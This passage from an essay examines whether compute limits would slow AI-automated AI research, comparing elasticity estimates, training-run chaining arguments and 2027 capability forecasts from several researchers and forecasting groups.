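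$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same amount of computing. At $\sigma = 1$, the formula becomes the rule Cotra used, in which progress grows with the square root of labour.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
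|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave a value well above 1, which would let automated labour replace a great deal of computing. A second model, which assumed that experiments near the size of the best AI models need more computing as those models grow, gave a value close to 0. At that value, extra labour would achieve almost nothing without extra computing.

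Four companies over a decade provide too little data to choose between the two models. Which one is right depends largely on whether small experiments are good enough. If they are, the same chips can test many more ideas as software improves, but if research needs experiments near full size, the number of useful tests hardly rises.

Davidson had argued earlier in 2025 that history suggests algorithmic progress can come from small experiments. The largest training runs grew so quickly that companies could run fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithms kept improving. This is some evidence for the argument, but many other things changed in the same years, including the number of researchers.

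Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Tadepalli attributes the lack of bottlenecks to Anthropic's ability to keep adding computing power for experiments. If so, the finding is weak evidence about how research would go on a fixed stock of chips, the case Eth and Davidson analyse.

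If a year's progress requires three full-scale training runs, each of which takes two months and depends on the one before, no number of agents could compress that year into less than six months. In another 2025 essay, on whether the need to retrain models would block a software intelligence explosion, Davidson argues that better algorithms can also shorten training runs. If each generation of algorithms were four times as efficient as the last, developers could use part of that gain to halve the length of the next run. A series that began with a four-month run would then take $4 + 2 + 1 + \dots$ months, never more than eight in total.

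That reply works only if the gains keep coming at that rate, and developers who shorten their runs give up some capability. The reply also leaves out other delays, such as the time it takes to build new evaluators or learn from how people use a released model. Nobody has published a count of how often one large run at a leading company had to wait for another, so the limit could be anywhere from slight to severe.

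### Forecasts for 2027 and later

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching that speedup by November at under 4%. The forecasters all now expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company would rather keep its AI researchers than its human ones. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

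They estimated these dates in several ways. Extrapolating the growth in the speedup that staff report gives mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. Neither extrapolation accounts for AI speeding up its own improvement. Their simplest model extends the trend in *research taste*, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and gives the second half of 2027. Their full model, which adds the effects of further automation, gives February 2027 if AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast.

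Taste matters for parallel research because an AI researcher that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them, and so uses less computing power and fewer rounds. A thousand copies with poor taste would mostly waste computing power. If taste keeps improving at its recent pace, the limits of running more agents in parallel will matter less than today's experiments with agents suggest.

However, the forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 comes from an acceleration of 1.9, with AI causing 80% of the speedup. Replacing 1.9 with METR's estimate for all developers, 1.4, would lower the figure to 1.3. Keeping 1.9 but using Tadepalli's lower share for AI would lower it to 1.4. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so these lower figures would have surprised forecasters much less. Lifland and colleagues also haven't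 settled why their earlier model was wrong.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued for a much longer wait in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) because research effort and computing for experiments complement each other, so automating the effort leaves computing as the limit. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Erdil's co-founder Matthew Barnett makes a similar point about "data and compute bottlenecks". On this view, thousands of automated researchers would soon run short of chips, and progress would again depend on how quickly companies can build and power more of them.

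Anthropic could help settle the disagreement by publishing how much the computing power it uses for experiments has grown since October 2025. If that computing power has grown little, AI labour has replaced a good deal of computing, and the 2027 forecasts become more plausible. If it has grown several-fold, the past year shows what more agents and chips can do together, which does not answer Erdil's objection.
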